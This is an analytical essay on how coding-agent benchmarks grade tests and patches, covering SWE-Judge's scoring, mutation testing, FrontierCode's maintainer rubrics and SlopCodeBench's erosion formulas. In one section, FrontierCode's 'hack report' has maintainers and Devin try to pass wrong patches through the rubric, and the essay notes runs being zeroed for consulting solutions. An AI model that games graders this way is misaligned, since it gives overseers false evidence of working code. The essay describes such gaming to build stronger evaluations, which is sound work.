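Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into working code to see whether the tests fail. SWE-Judge used it in a full run by Qwen-3.5 on Open Library, an online book catalogue. The issue asked for a higher limit on the number of conditions in a search query. This required changing a configuration file and adding a matching constant, `FILTER_BOOK_LIMIT`, to the code. The agent made both changes and wrote a test for each. SWE-Judge confirmed that the tests passed, restored the old versions of the two files, and ran the tests again. Both tests failed for the right reason and earned full dynamic marks.

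Restoring the old files shows only whether the agent's tests fail when the fix is completely absent. Those tests check that the constant and the setting exist, so they would probably still pass if the constant were present but the search code ignored it.

SWE-Judge also seems to inject faults less often than its scoring scale requires. Guan and colleagues recorded it injecting faults in 4.8% of full-run evaluations and running tests at all in 45.7%. Yet five of the six models averaged over 70% of the dynamic marks for tests. A judge has to run tests to establish that they fail without the fix and pass with it. Some runs may have gone unrecorded because they were part of a larger script, but it is unclear what evidence many of these dynamic marks are based on.

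Mutation testing extends fault injection to many small faults. A tool or a language model makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original fails on the mutant. Suppose a shop offers free delivery to members and on orders of at least 50 euros:

```python
def free_delivery(total, member):
    return member or total >= 50
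```

An agent writes two tests for non-members. One checks that an order of 80 euros gets free delivery, and the other checks that an order of 20 euros does not. Here are the test results for five mutants.

| Mutant | Changed line | Result with the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return member and total >= 50` | Killed by the 80-euro order |
| 2 | `return member or total < 50` | Killed by both orders |
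| 3 | `return member or total > 50` | Survives |
| 4 | `return total >= 50` | Survives |
| 5 | `return total >= 50 or member` | Behaves exactly like the original |

No test can kill mutant 5, so it does not count. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

mutation score = killed / (killed + surviving)

Here the score is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%. Adding a test with an order of exactly 50 euros kills mutant 3 and raises the score to 75%. Adding another with a member's order of 20 euros kills mutant 4 and raises it to 100%. The original two tests run every line of the function, so line coverage is 100% from the start. *MIST-RL* (2026) makes the general point that coverage shows which code the tests reach, but not whether they check the result.

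A test suite can have a low mutation score because it does not reach the mutants or because it reaches them without killing them. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) separates these causes by also counting the mutants that the tests reach. For example, a suite that reaches 60 of 100 mutants and kills 45 has a mutation score of 45%, but it kills 75% of the mutants it reaches. Most of the surviving mutants, 40 of 55, are in code the suite never runs.

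The mutation score is better for comparing test suites than for judging one in isolation. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) notes that the score has no validated absolute scale, and cites research in which it correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults among suites of equal size. Higher-ranked suites still tended to detect more faults. Even respected projects score far below 100%. In the samples the paper compares, tests by Claude and human-written tests from Django and the data library Pandas all killed between 45% and 54% of mutants.

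*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 165 applications with an average of 74 mutants each. Every mutant breaks one stated requirement, and the benchmark includes only mutants that the reference tests kill, so a perfect score is possible. The agent sees only a written specification. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests killed only 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of the tests passed on the correct program. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four models each killed less than 40%. In one application, a command named `run` had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored the second path. Opus tested two paths and killed the mutant, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tested one and missed it, the same kind of gap as in the coreutils test.

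### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also be too strict, like the Pylint test that required a particular function name. SWE-Cycle's two-phase check runs the tests on only one corrected version of the code, so it can't detect whether they would fail a different correct fix.

*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' tests against five correct implementations of each of 300 tasks, including the reference solution, and five incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of 14 configurations, wrote tests that satisfied the ordinary fail-to-pass rule on 59.7% of the tasks, but its tests also accepted all the correct implementations and rejected all the incorrect ones on only 28.0%. GLM 5.3 rejected the largest share of incorrect implementations among the six leading configurations, 86.3%, but it accepted only 50.3% of the correct alternatives and came last of the six overall.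 The 28.0% depends on the number of implementations, since each extra one is another chance to fail, but the drop from 59.7% shows how often tests that work with a single reference solution can misjudge other implementations.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, try to remove both kinds of fault before they use a test. They build benchmark tasks from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, which rarely include usable tests, so an agent has to write them. The procedure has four steps:

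1. One agent makes up to five mutants of the reference solution, each of which breaks exactly one requirement.
2. A second agent writes the tests without seeing the mutants. The tests must pass on the reference solution three times, fail on the original code and kill every mutant.
3. If a mutant survives, the second agent learns which requirement it breaks, what input triggers the fault and what goes wrong, but not which lines differ. This makes it harder to write a test that fits only that mutant.
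4. A third agent attempts the task without seeing the tests. The second agent reads the resulting patch, decides whether it meets the requirements, and revises the tests if they give a different verdict.

The first usable versions of the tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (20.7%). One of these came from a server with a list of allowed visitors, which can contain single addresses, address ranges or both. The server should admit everyone if the list is empty. The mutant treated the list as empty if either kind of entry was missing, so a server that listed only ranges admitted everyone. The first tests missed it because they used only lists with both kinds of entry. The revised tests include a list with just one range and check that the server refuses an address outside it.

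Lu and colleagues compared the first and final versions of the tests on 30 tasks where the procedure had changed them. They ran both versions on patches written by two models and used GPT-6 Astra to judge which patches were correct.

| Patches by | Tests | Correct patches rejected | Incorrect patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | First version | 68.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Final version | 34.0% | 24.3% |
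| GPT-5.5 | First version | 80.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Final version | 48.9% | 30.0% |

The final tests rejected fewer correct patches but accepted more incorrect ones, even though they killed every mutant. Lu and colleagues attribute this to loosening assertions that had been too rigid. Five mutants are evidently a small sample of the mistakes agents make. The procedure still improved the tests overall, since false rejections fell by about twice as much as false acceptances rose.

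### Results on the isolated test task

Guan and colleagues tested the same six models as on the environment task. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Static score | Dynamic score | Average score | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 67.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 60.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 46.0 |
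| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 33.3 |

The average score is at least 20 points above the solve rate for every model, and the gap is widest for GPT-5.4, at 75.4% against 42.1%. The solve rates of GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 are nine points apart, but they do not show how much the two models' unsuccessful tests differ in quality. When GPT-5.4 missed full marks, it earned about 2.3 of the 4 points on average, compared with about 1.2 for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.4's unsuccessful tests were typically flawed but usable as a starting point, whereas many of MiniMax-M2.7's were close to worthless.

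GPT-5.4's low solve rate comes mainly from the tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, where it got full marks on 40.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 85.8%. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the two scored 40.9% and 45.8%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4's solve rate here is the same on both sets, and its static score is higher on Pro (81.0%) than on Verified (69.0%), although Guan and colleagues write that all models do worse on Pro.

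They don't explain this exception. GPT-5.4's median output was 2,600 tokens (word fragments) per task, against 7,300 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and shorter tests may cover fewer scenarios. But GLM-5.1 wrote only 3,000 and got full marks on 77.3% of the Verified tasks. Memorization may also contribute, because the static score is higher for tests that overlap with the developers' tests, and a model that memorized those in training would have an advantage.

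## Scoring the code

Code quality covers both whether a change works and whether it is well made. A change works if it resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. It is well made if other developers can read it, it follows the project's conventions, and it doesn't make the program harder to change later. Often a change has only one of these qualities. For example, a patch that copies the same thirty lines into four files may pass every test. Tests mostly measure whether a change works, which helps explain why the evaluation group METR found that maintainers would not accept many patches from models with high benchmark scores.

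### SWE-Cycle's scale

SWE-Judge uses the issue and the reference patch to identify what caused the bug, how the program should behave and which edge cases matter. It then checks the agent's patch against that list to give the static score. For the dynamic score, it runs tests and reads the full log.

| Mark | Static score | Dynamic score, isolated task | Dynamic score, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
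| 0 | The patch is empty, unrelated to the issue or fundamentally wrong | The tests cannot run, or at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test fails | The environment prevents the code from running, or every functional test fails |
| 1 | The direction is right, but the fix is incomplete or changes more than it should | All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, but a PASS_TO_PASS test newly fails | Some functional tests pass: the core works, but edge cases or secondary cases do not |
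| 2 | The fix is complete, deals with the root cause and stays within a reasonable scope | All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, and no PASS_TO_PASS test newly fails | All or almost all tests pass |

Dynamic code scores from the isolated task and from a full run are not comparable, because both the scales and the tests differ. A patch that passes nine of ten target tests gets 0 on the isolated scale. In a full run it gets at least 1, and perhaps 2, since the full-run scale doesn't define "almost all". The isolated task uses the developers' tests, while a full run uses the agent's own, which SWE-Judge improves if they are poor.

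The scale barely measures how well a patch is made. Scope is the only aspect of structure it covers, yet Guan and colleagues treat a falling static score as a loss of structural quality. A correct and complete patch could get full marks even if it were full of confusing names and copied code. A patch gets a static score of 1 whether it changes too much or fixes too little, so the score doesn't show which fault the judge found.

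### An equivalent fix, a partial fix and a regression

A task from Valkey, an in-memory database, shows how SWE-Judge scores an unusual solution. The developers fixed a bug involving permission checks by changing the table that describes each command, whereas the agent's code looked up the command being executed and handled the case where no command was being executed. The agent's patch passed all the target tests and broke nothing else. The script grader gave it 0, while SWE-Judge gave it full marks.

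Guan and colleagues report that the script's tests passed, yet they explain the zero by saying that those tests were tied to the developers' implementation. Tests tied to it in that way would have failed. Their account of a patch for Teleport, a tool that controls access to servers, has the same problem. All 13 target tests passed, and they say the script gave a zero because the agent changed a different set of files from the developers, but SWE-bench's rule doesn't compare files. Both cases show that SWE-Judge can recognise an equivalent fix, but a script that followed the SWE-bench rule should have accepted these patches too.

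The PHPSpreadsheet patch is a partial fix that stopped the immediate error but left out related changes. Its one point out of four almost certainly came from the static score, because a failed target test reduces the dynamic score on the isolated scale to zero.

In the Django task numbered 13590, the agent fixed the reported bug and broke something else. The bug affected named tuples, which are Python records whose fields have names. Python builds a named tuple from separate values but builds a list from a single collection:

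```python
Point(*[3, 5])   # works: the star passes 3 and 5 separately
list(*[3, 5])    # TypeError: list accepts only one argument
```

Django originally passed a single collection in every case, which failed for named tuples. The agent's patch passed separate values in every case, which failed for lists and ordinary tuples. The developers' fix first checks whether the type is a named tuple. The target test passed with the agent's patch, but five PASS_TO_PASS tests failed with a `TypeError`. The script checked only the target test and gave full marks, while SWE-Judge ran the whole suite and gave 0.25. SWE-bench would also have rejected the patch because it requires both the target test and the PASS_TO_PASS tests to pass.

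The Django patch and the PHPSpreadsheet patch have the same total for nearly opposite reasons. Under the published scale, a patch that passes its target tests but causes a regression earns one dynamic point, which leaves nothing for the static score. That is harsh for a patch that was on the right track. A total of 0.25 can also describe either a safe fix that needs more work or a fix that would break working queries. Anyone choosing between the two would need to see the static and dynamic scores separately.

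### Results on the isolated code task

The table shows the results for the same six models as before. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Static score | Dynamic score | Average score | Solve rate | Solve rate, Verified tasks | Solve rate, Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 39.7 | 52.0 | 29.1 |
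| GLM-5.1 | 66.0 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64.4 | 51.1 | 57.7 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 22.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 47.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 56.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 19.2 |

Every model has its lowest solve rate on this task. The top three models are within about two percentage points of one another, too close to rank. Patches that miss full marks also earn less than tests that miss full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's imperfect patches earn about 1.5 of the 4 points on average, compared with about 2.6 for its imperfect tests. The scale causes part of this difference, because a patch loses both dynamic points if it fails a single target test.

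The scores on SWE-Bench Pro tasks may be unreliable. From the Verified tasks to the Pro tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's static score falls by 10.5 points, from 74.0% to 63.5%, but its dynamic score falls by 26.5 points, from 70.0% to 43.5%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 show almost the same pattern. The Pro patches may contain more faults that only running the code reveals. But OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public Pro tasks are broken, and SWE-Cycle's isolated dynamic score depends on their tests, so some patches that look right on reading but fail the tests may be correct.

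### FrontierCode's criteria

FrontierCode is meant to answer both questions about code by testing whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition published in June 2026. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare agents.

More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks, which draw on 36 repositories, and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, style and linting (automatic checks for common coding faults). It has to infer the rest, as an outside contributor would. Grading covers six areas.

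| Area | Method | The patch meets the criterion if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: does the patch solve the problem? | Run reference tests, which a language model first adapts to the patch in complex tasks | All the tests pass |
| Regressions: does it break existing features? | Run a command in the repository | The command finishes without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness: does it pass the build, lint and style checks? | Run a command in the repository | The command finishes without an error |
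| Tests: do the agent's tests capture the desired behaviour? | Run them on the old code | They fail |
| Scope: does the patch touch only what it needs to? | Check which files changed, by how much and sometimes where | The changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality: is it readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | A language model reviews the patch against written instructions | The model's score reaches a threshold |

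The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover problems that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result, poor performance or a change to files that should stay untouched. Non-blockers include style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

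Adapting the tests deals with narrow ones, such as the Pylint test that imports `get_annotation`. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the application code, so that details such as function names and error messages match. The adapted tests then run as usual. In the Pylint task, changing the name in the import would probably be enough. The risk is that the model's edits also hide a real failure. When Lu, Zeng and colleagues revised tests so that they rejected fewer correct patches, the tests accepted more incorrect ones, and mutagent could have the same effect. Lu, Pan and colleagues give no separate error rate for mutagent.

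The scope limits come in three forms. The first lists the files the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. The second caps the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of files. In the third, a language model checks that the changes stay inside a particular part of a file, such as one function. The first two don't need a model, but a good patch can fail a fixed cap if it needs one more file than the maintainer expected.

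FrontierCode checks the agent's tests less strictly than SWE-Cycle does. It requires only that the tests fail on the old code, so a test that stops on an import error fully meets the criterion, whereas SWE-Cycle would give it one of two dynamic marks. A test that always fails would also meet the criterion, and would be caught only if another criterion runs the agent's tests on the new code.

### Attacking and calibrating a rubric

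A rubric is harder to check than a test. A test sorts patches into right and wrong, and its author can look through each group for mistakes. With a rubric, two correct patches may deserve different scores, so the author has to compare several patches and see whether the better ones score higher.

FrontierCode's maintainers do this in stages. They first write down the reason for each criterion. Then they attack the rubric from both sides in what Cognition calls a hack report:

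- The maintainer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch. Devin looks for further tricks. If one works, the rubric is too loose.
- The maintainer writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.

To calibrate the rubric, the maintainer writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0% and 100%. If a rubric gave all four similar scores, it would not separate good patches from mediocre ones. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers also attempt a random subset of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

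These are sensible precautions, and the second attack addresses the fault that OpenAI found most often in SWE-bench Verified. However, the evidence that they work is thin. Lu, Pan and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks. These claims differ because a false positive is a wrong patch that the grader accepts, while misclassifications also include correct patches that it rejects. A relative figure also doesn't show how common the errors are, since an 81% reduction could be from 20% to 3.8% or from 5% to 0.95%. Cognition did the analysis itself, on tasks that outsiders cannot inspect.

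### Two patches that behave alike

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and always prints to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages. The agent then has to use the helper for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's rubric requires the first form below, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

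```cpp
// What the rubric requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error and `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes there. Testing the program's output therefore can't distinguish them. They differ only if someone later changes the helper, for example to send warnings to a log file. The first version would then send the whole message to the file, while the second would send only the first line there and still print the rest on the screen.

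The criterion is a blocker, so the second version scores zero however good the rest of the patch is. The complaint is fair, because the task requires the helper in every warning and the second line is part of the warning. It is less clear that the problem should block a merge, since a reviewer could request the change in one comment and the agent could make it in a minute. If the maintainer had made the criterion a non-blocker, the same patch would have lost only that criterion's weight. Much of the score therefore depends on how severe the maintainer considers the problem, and reasonable maintainers could disagree about that.

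### FrontierCode scores from June to October 2026

FrontierCode 1.0 has three nested sets of tasks: Extended has all 150, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest. Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning effort (a setting for how long the model thinks) and reported results from the effort with the best average. This favours models with more settings, since each extra setting is another chance of a lucky average.

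Claude Opus 4.8 came first on all three sets, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% and Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, 3.8%. Diamond has only 50 tasks, so the differences among the last three mean little. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens Claude Opus 4.8 used.

Because the task sets are nested, we can roughly estimate scores on the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 must have scored about 55% on the 50 tasks in Main that are not in Diamond, and about 87% on the 50 easiest. Kimi K2.6 scored about 79% on the easiest 50, so those tasks barely separate a leading model from a much weaker one. The low Diamond scores partly reflect how Cognition divided the tasks.

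Version 1.1 tightened the rules on internet use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the grader flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a larger revision released in October, draws its tasks from 55% more repositories and includes security patches and performance work. The average reference solution changes 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The table shows the scores on both versions in percent.

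| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

The eight models' scores span 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0, so the new version separates the two leaders more clearly from the rest. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, drops from third place to sixth, so the revision does not seem to favour the company that made it.

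Many of the new blockers concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness requirements that the agent should infer. For example, the description may mention a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. Some of the added difficulty therefore lies in making the change work, although the benchmark is best known for measuring how well the change is made.

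Cognition lets other model developers use the evaluation but keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. This prevents the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that found faulty tests there. Ganhotra argues that a leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. FrontierCode's public materials describe its procedures in detail, but an outsider can't use them to check an individual verdict.

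Scores published elsewhere are not always an independent check. Epoch AI, for instance, takes its FrontierCode 1.1 results from Cognition's leaderboard. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis provides a better check, since by November 2026 it was running its own implementation of version 2.0. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* lists 132 tasks with three attempts at each. An outside firm can catch mistakes in how Cognition runs the agents, but if it uses the same rubrics, it will repeat any mistakes in them.

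### SlopCodeBench's formulas

A benchmark can also measure code quality without a judge. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with two formulas, which it applies to programs that an agent has to keep extending. It has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint of each problem and adds features to its own code at each later one, without access to the earlier conversation. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and three checkpoints later for Go, Rust and Java. If it scattered assumptions about Python through the code at the start, it has to rewrite much of that code later. Hidden tests check only the program's external behavior, so the agent is free to choose its own design.

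The first formula measures structural erosion, the tendency of complexity to pile up in a few large functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function: one, plus one for each branching point such as an `if`. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

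Suppose a program has three functions. The first has complexity 4 and 16 lines, the second complexity 3 and 9 lines, and the third complexity 15 and 100 lines. Their masses are 16, 9 and 150, and only the third exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 150 / 175, or 0.86. The agent then has to add a feature with five branches, which it can do in two ways that give the program the same behavior. If it puts the branches into the third function, which grows to complexity 20 and 121 lines, erosion rises to 220 / 245, or 0.90. If it writes a new function with complexity 6 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 150 / 205, or 0.73.

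The second formula measures verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during the problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one shared helper.

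The results also show that running only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states outright, can miss large differences in erosion. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 67.3% of checkpoints and GPT-5.5 at 66.8%, but their average erosion was 0.75 and 0.49 respectively.

Prompts can improve the code's structure. When Orlanski and colleagues listed bad habits for the agent to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The difference is only 11 checkpoints, and GPT-5.3 Codex passed no fewer with the same prompt, so it is uncertain whether making code tidier reduces correctness. In most cases the prompts lowered the initial erosion and verbosity but did not stop the code from getting worse over time.

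Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-written Python repositories. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the repositories. The verbosity comparison is slightly biased against the agents because the 137 patterns came partly from wasteful code that agents had written. A list based on human habits might have narrowed the gap. The erosion formula doesn't have this bias, and the agents' average was still twice as high. However, the programs were of different kinds, since the agents wrote small tools from scratch in a few sessions, while many of the repositories are established projects.

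Anyone can recompute these scores and get the same answer, which is not true of a language model's review. But the formulas capture only a small part of what makes code good. They don't measure whether names make sense or the code follows the project's conventions, and neither would detect the problem with `LOG_WARNING()`. An agent could also lower its erosion score by splitting a function of complexity 11 into two arbitrary halves, which might make the code harder to follow.

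### Whose taste the criteria encode

A common objection to grading quality is that the criteria reflect the taste of whoever wrote them. A commentary on the benchmark, *FrontierCode* (2026), argues that careful procedures move the decision about what good code is from a single annotator to a group of maintainers and Cognition researchers, but that it remains a matter of judgement. The result is more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective.

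Lu, Pan and colleagues agree that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective". They argue that the score should measure the maintainer's standards, because the maintainer decides what gets merged into a repository. They use the attacks, the calibration and the reviews to guard against a rubric that fails to express those standards. This is a good reason to use the score to judge whether a particular maintainer would accept a patch, but a weaker reason to treat it as a measure of good code in general. They do not report how often a second maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers, which would show how much the score depends on the individual maintainer.

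There is some evidence that the rubrics are stricter than maintainers normally are. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0, and the audits behind these changes often found subtle edge cases that the original had missed. Some differences may have other causes, such as a task that combines several pull requests. But when the reference solution corrects code that a project had merged, agents have to meet a higher standard than the project's own contributors did.

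The commentary advises people choosing an agent to look more at the absolute scores than at which agent comes first. However, the absolute scores are most affected by taste, because they depend on how many criteria the maintainers treat as blockers. The same Claude Opus 5.5 model scored 9.1 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. The order at the top was steadier, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra first and second on both versions.

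## How the judge reaches its scores

SWE-Judge decides which files to read and which commands to run, unlike a script grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6's full run on the forum software NodeBB shows the whole procedure.

### The NodeBB evaluation

NodeBB lets users upload avatars and cover photos. The task was to delete the image files from the server's disk when users remove these pictures. SWE-Judge made 47 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command), which Guan and colleagues group into six steps:

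1. SWE-Judge read the issue and the reference patch. The developers' fix deletes files by name pattern, so it removes every image that has accumulated for a user.
2. It read the agent's changes and found an important difference. The agent's code looks up the current image and deletes only that file.
3. It checked the environment, which worked and earned 4 out of 4.
4. It scored the agent's tests. They covered three of the four main scenarios but not the deletion of a whole account. With the fix removed, they stopped because a function was missing, not because files were left on the disk. The tests earned 2 out of 4.
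5. Because the static score for tests was below 2, it wrote a test for the missing scenario. The test creates dummy profile images, deletes the account and checks that no files remain. Three files remained. SWE-Judge then fixed a problem with a file path and ran the test again, which confirmed that the agent's code leaves files behind.
6. It scored the code. Three of the four scenarios worked and account deletion did not, so the code earned 2 out of 4.

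The run scored 8 of 12 points, or 0.667. It probably lost a point because of the fifth step. The agent's own tests covered only the three scenarios in which its code worked, so the code would have received full dynamic marks on those tests alone. The agent had edited the file that handles account deletion, so it evidently treated deletion as part of the task and didn't detect that its solution was incomplete.

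A test that the judge writes is new code and can have faults of its own, as the file-path problem shows. The three leftover files in the first run might have come from the wrong path rather than a mistake by the agent. SWE-Judge ran the test again in this case, but no person reviews such a test before it affects a score.

### Usual actions and running time

The table shows what SWE-Judge did in its evaluations of full runs.

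| Action | Average number per evaluation | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the environment and files | 16.5 | 99.9% |
| Review the agent's changes | 9.7 | 100% |
| Read the reference material | 7.9 | 100% |
| Run tests | 1.6 | 45.7% |
| Check that the project builds | 0.4 | 36.1% |
| Write its own evaluation script | not given | 34.6% |
| Inject a fault | not given | 4.8% |
| All steps | 39.5 | |

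SWE-Judge uses about 34 of the 39.5 steps to read and inspect, and only two to run tests or builds. The missing test runs cast doubt on the dynamic scores for code as well as those for tests, because in a full run the code scores also depend on how many tests pass. Broken environments explain only some of the 54.3% of evaluations without a recorded test run, because five of the six models earned about 90% or more of the dynamic marks for environment. In the other evaluations, SWE-Judge may have inferred from reading that the tests would pass, or it may have run them without the runs being recorded.

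SWE-Judge took a median of 2.6 to 5 minutes to grade an isolated task, depending on the task and the model. For full runs, the median was 6 to 9 minutes for five of the models and 16 minutes for Kimi-K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 11.7 minutes to complete a full run, and SWE-Judge took 8 minutes to grade it. At that rate, grading one model's 489 full runs one after another would take about 65 hours, although a laboratory can grade many at once.

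### With and without the reference patch

The reference patch helped SWE-Judge detect the missing deletions in NodeBB, but it might also lead the judge to score patches that solve the problem differently too low. To test this, Guan and colleagues had SWE-Judge score 8,678 submissions (5,771 from isolated tasks and 2,907 full runs) with and without the reference patch. Scores are percentages.

| Work scored | With the reference | Without it | Difference in points |
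|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated task: code | 64.0 | 68.4 | +4.4 |
| Isolated task: tests | 64.1 | 66.4 | +2.3 |
| Full run: environment | 83.2 | 82.5 | −0.7 |
| Full run: code | 64.3 | 82.7 | +18.4 |
| Full run: tests | 62.9 | 68.1 | +5.3 |

Without the reference, environment scores hardly changed, since the judge can check most of what they measure by running a few commands. Code scores in full runs rose by 18.4 points. Guan and colleagues attribute the increase almost entirely to static scores, which they say rose by 0.17 while dynamic scores rose by 0.01. But the code score is the average of its static and dynamic parts, so if the dynamic part barely moved, the static part must have risen by about 36 points, or 0.36. The 0.17 may be an average over all the dimensions.

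There are two plausible explanations for the increase. Without a reference, SWE-Judge may overlook omissions like the one in NodeBB, especially when the agent's own tests pass. The scoring scale may also contribute. In a full run, a patch gets full static marks for code only if it is "highly aligned with gold direction", meaning that it takes much the same approach as the developers' fix. The scale for the isolated task has no such condition, and there the score rose by only 4.4 points. Part of the 18.4-point increase may therefore come from no longer penalizing patches that take a different approach.

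Guan and colleagues looked for such a penalty in the isolated tasks by counting how often SWE-Judge rejected valid work. They set the pass mark at half the available points and treated the script grader's verdict as correct. SWE-Judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of patches when it had the reference and 0.2% when it didn't. It wrongly accepted 8.7% with the reference and 14.3% without it. They conclude that the reference makes the judge more precise without making it more rigid.

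Treating the script grader as the truth undermines this conclusion. The patches most at risk of wrongful rejection are unusual but correct ones, such as the Valkey patch that the script scored 0. The analysis counts such a patch as wrong, so if the reference led SWE-Judge to reject it, the rejection would be recorded as correct. The same method gives a false acceptance rate of 35.2% for tests, which would be alarming if the script were reliable. The low pass mark, half the available points, also hides smaller penalties. A valid patch that drops from 4 points to 3 still passes, but it no longer counts towards the solve rate.

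Another analysis groups the isolated submissions by the score they received with the reference. Those with 3 of 4 points gained most when SWE-Judge scored them without it, rising from 0.75 to an average of 0.886. Those with full marks fell slightly, to 0.978. Guan and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the reference doesn't lower the scores of correct work, but submissions that already had full marks could only stay the same or fall. Any correct patches that lost a point for differing from the reference would be in the 3-point group, and the scores alone can't show whether that group gained because SWE-Judge missed faults or because it stopped penalising good alternatives.

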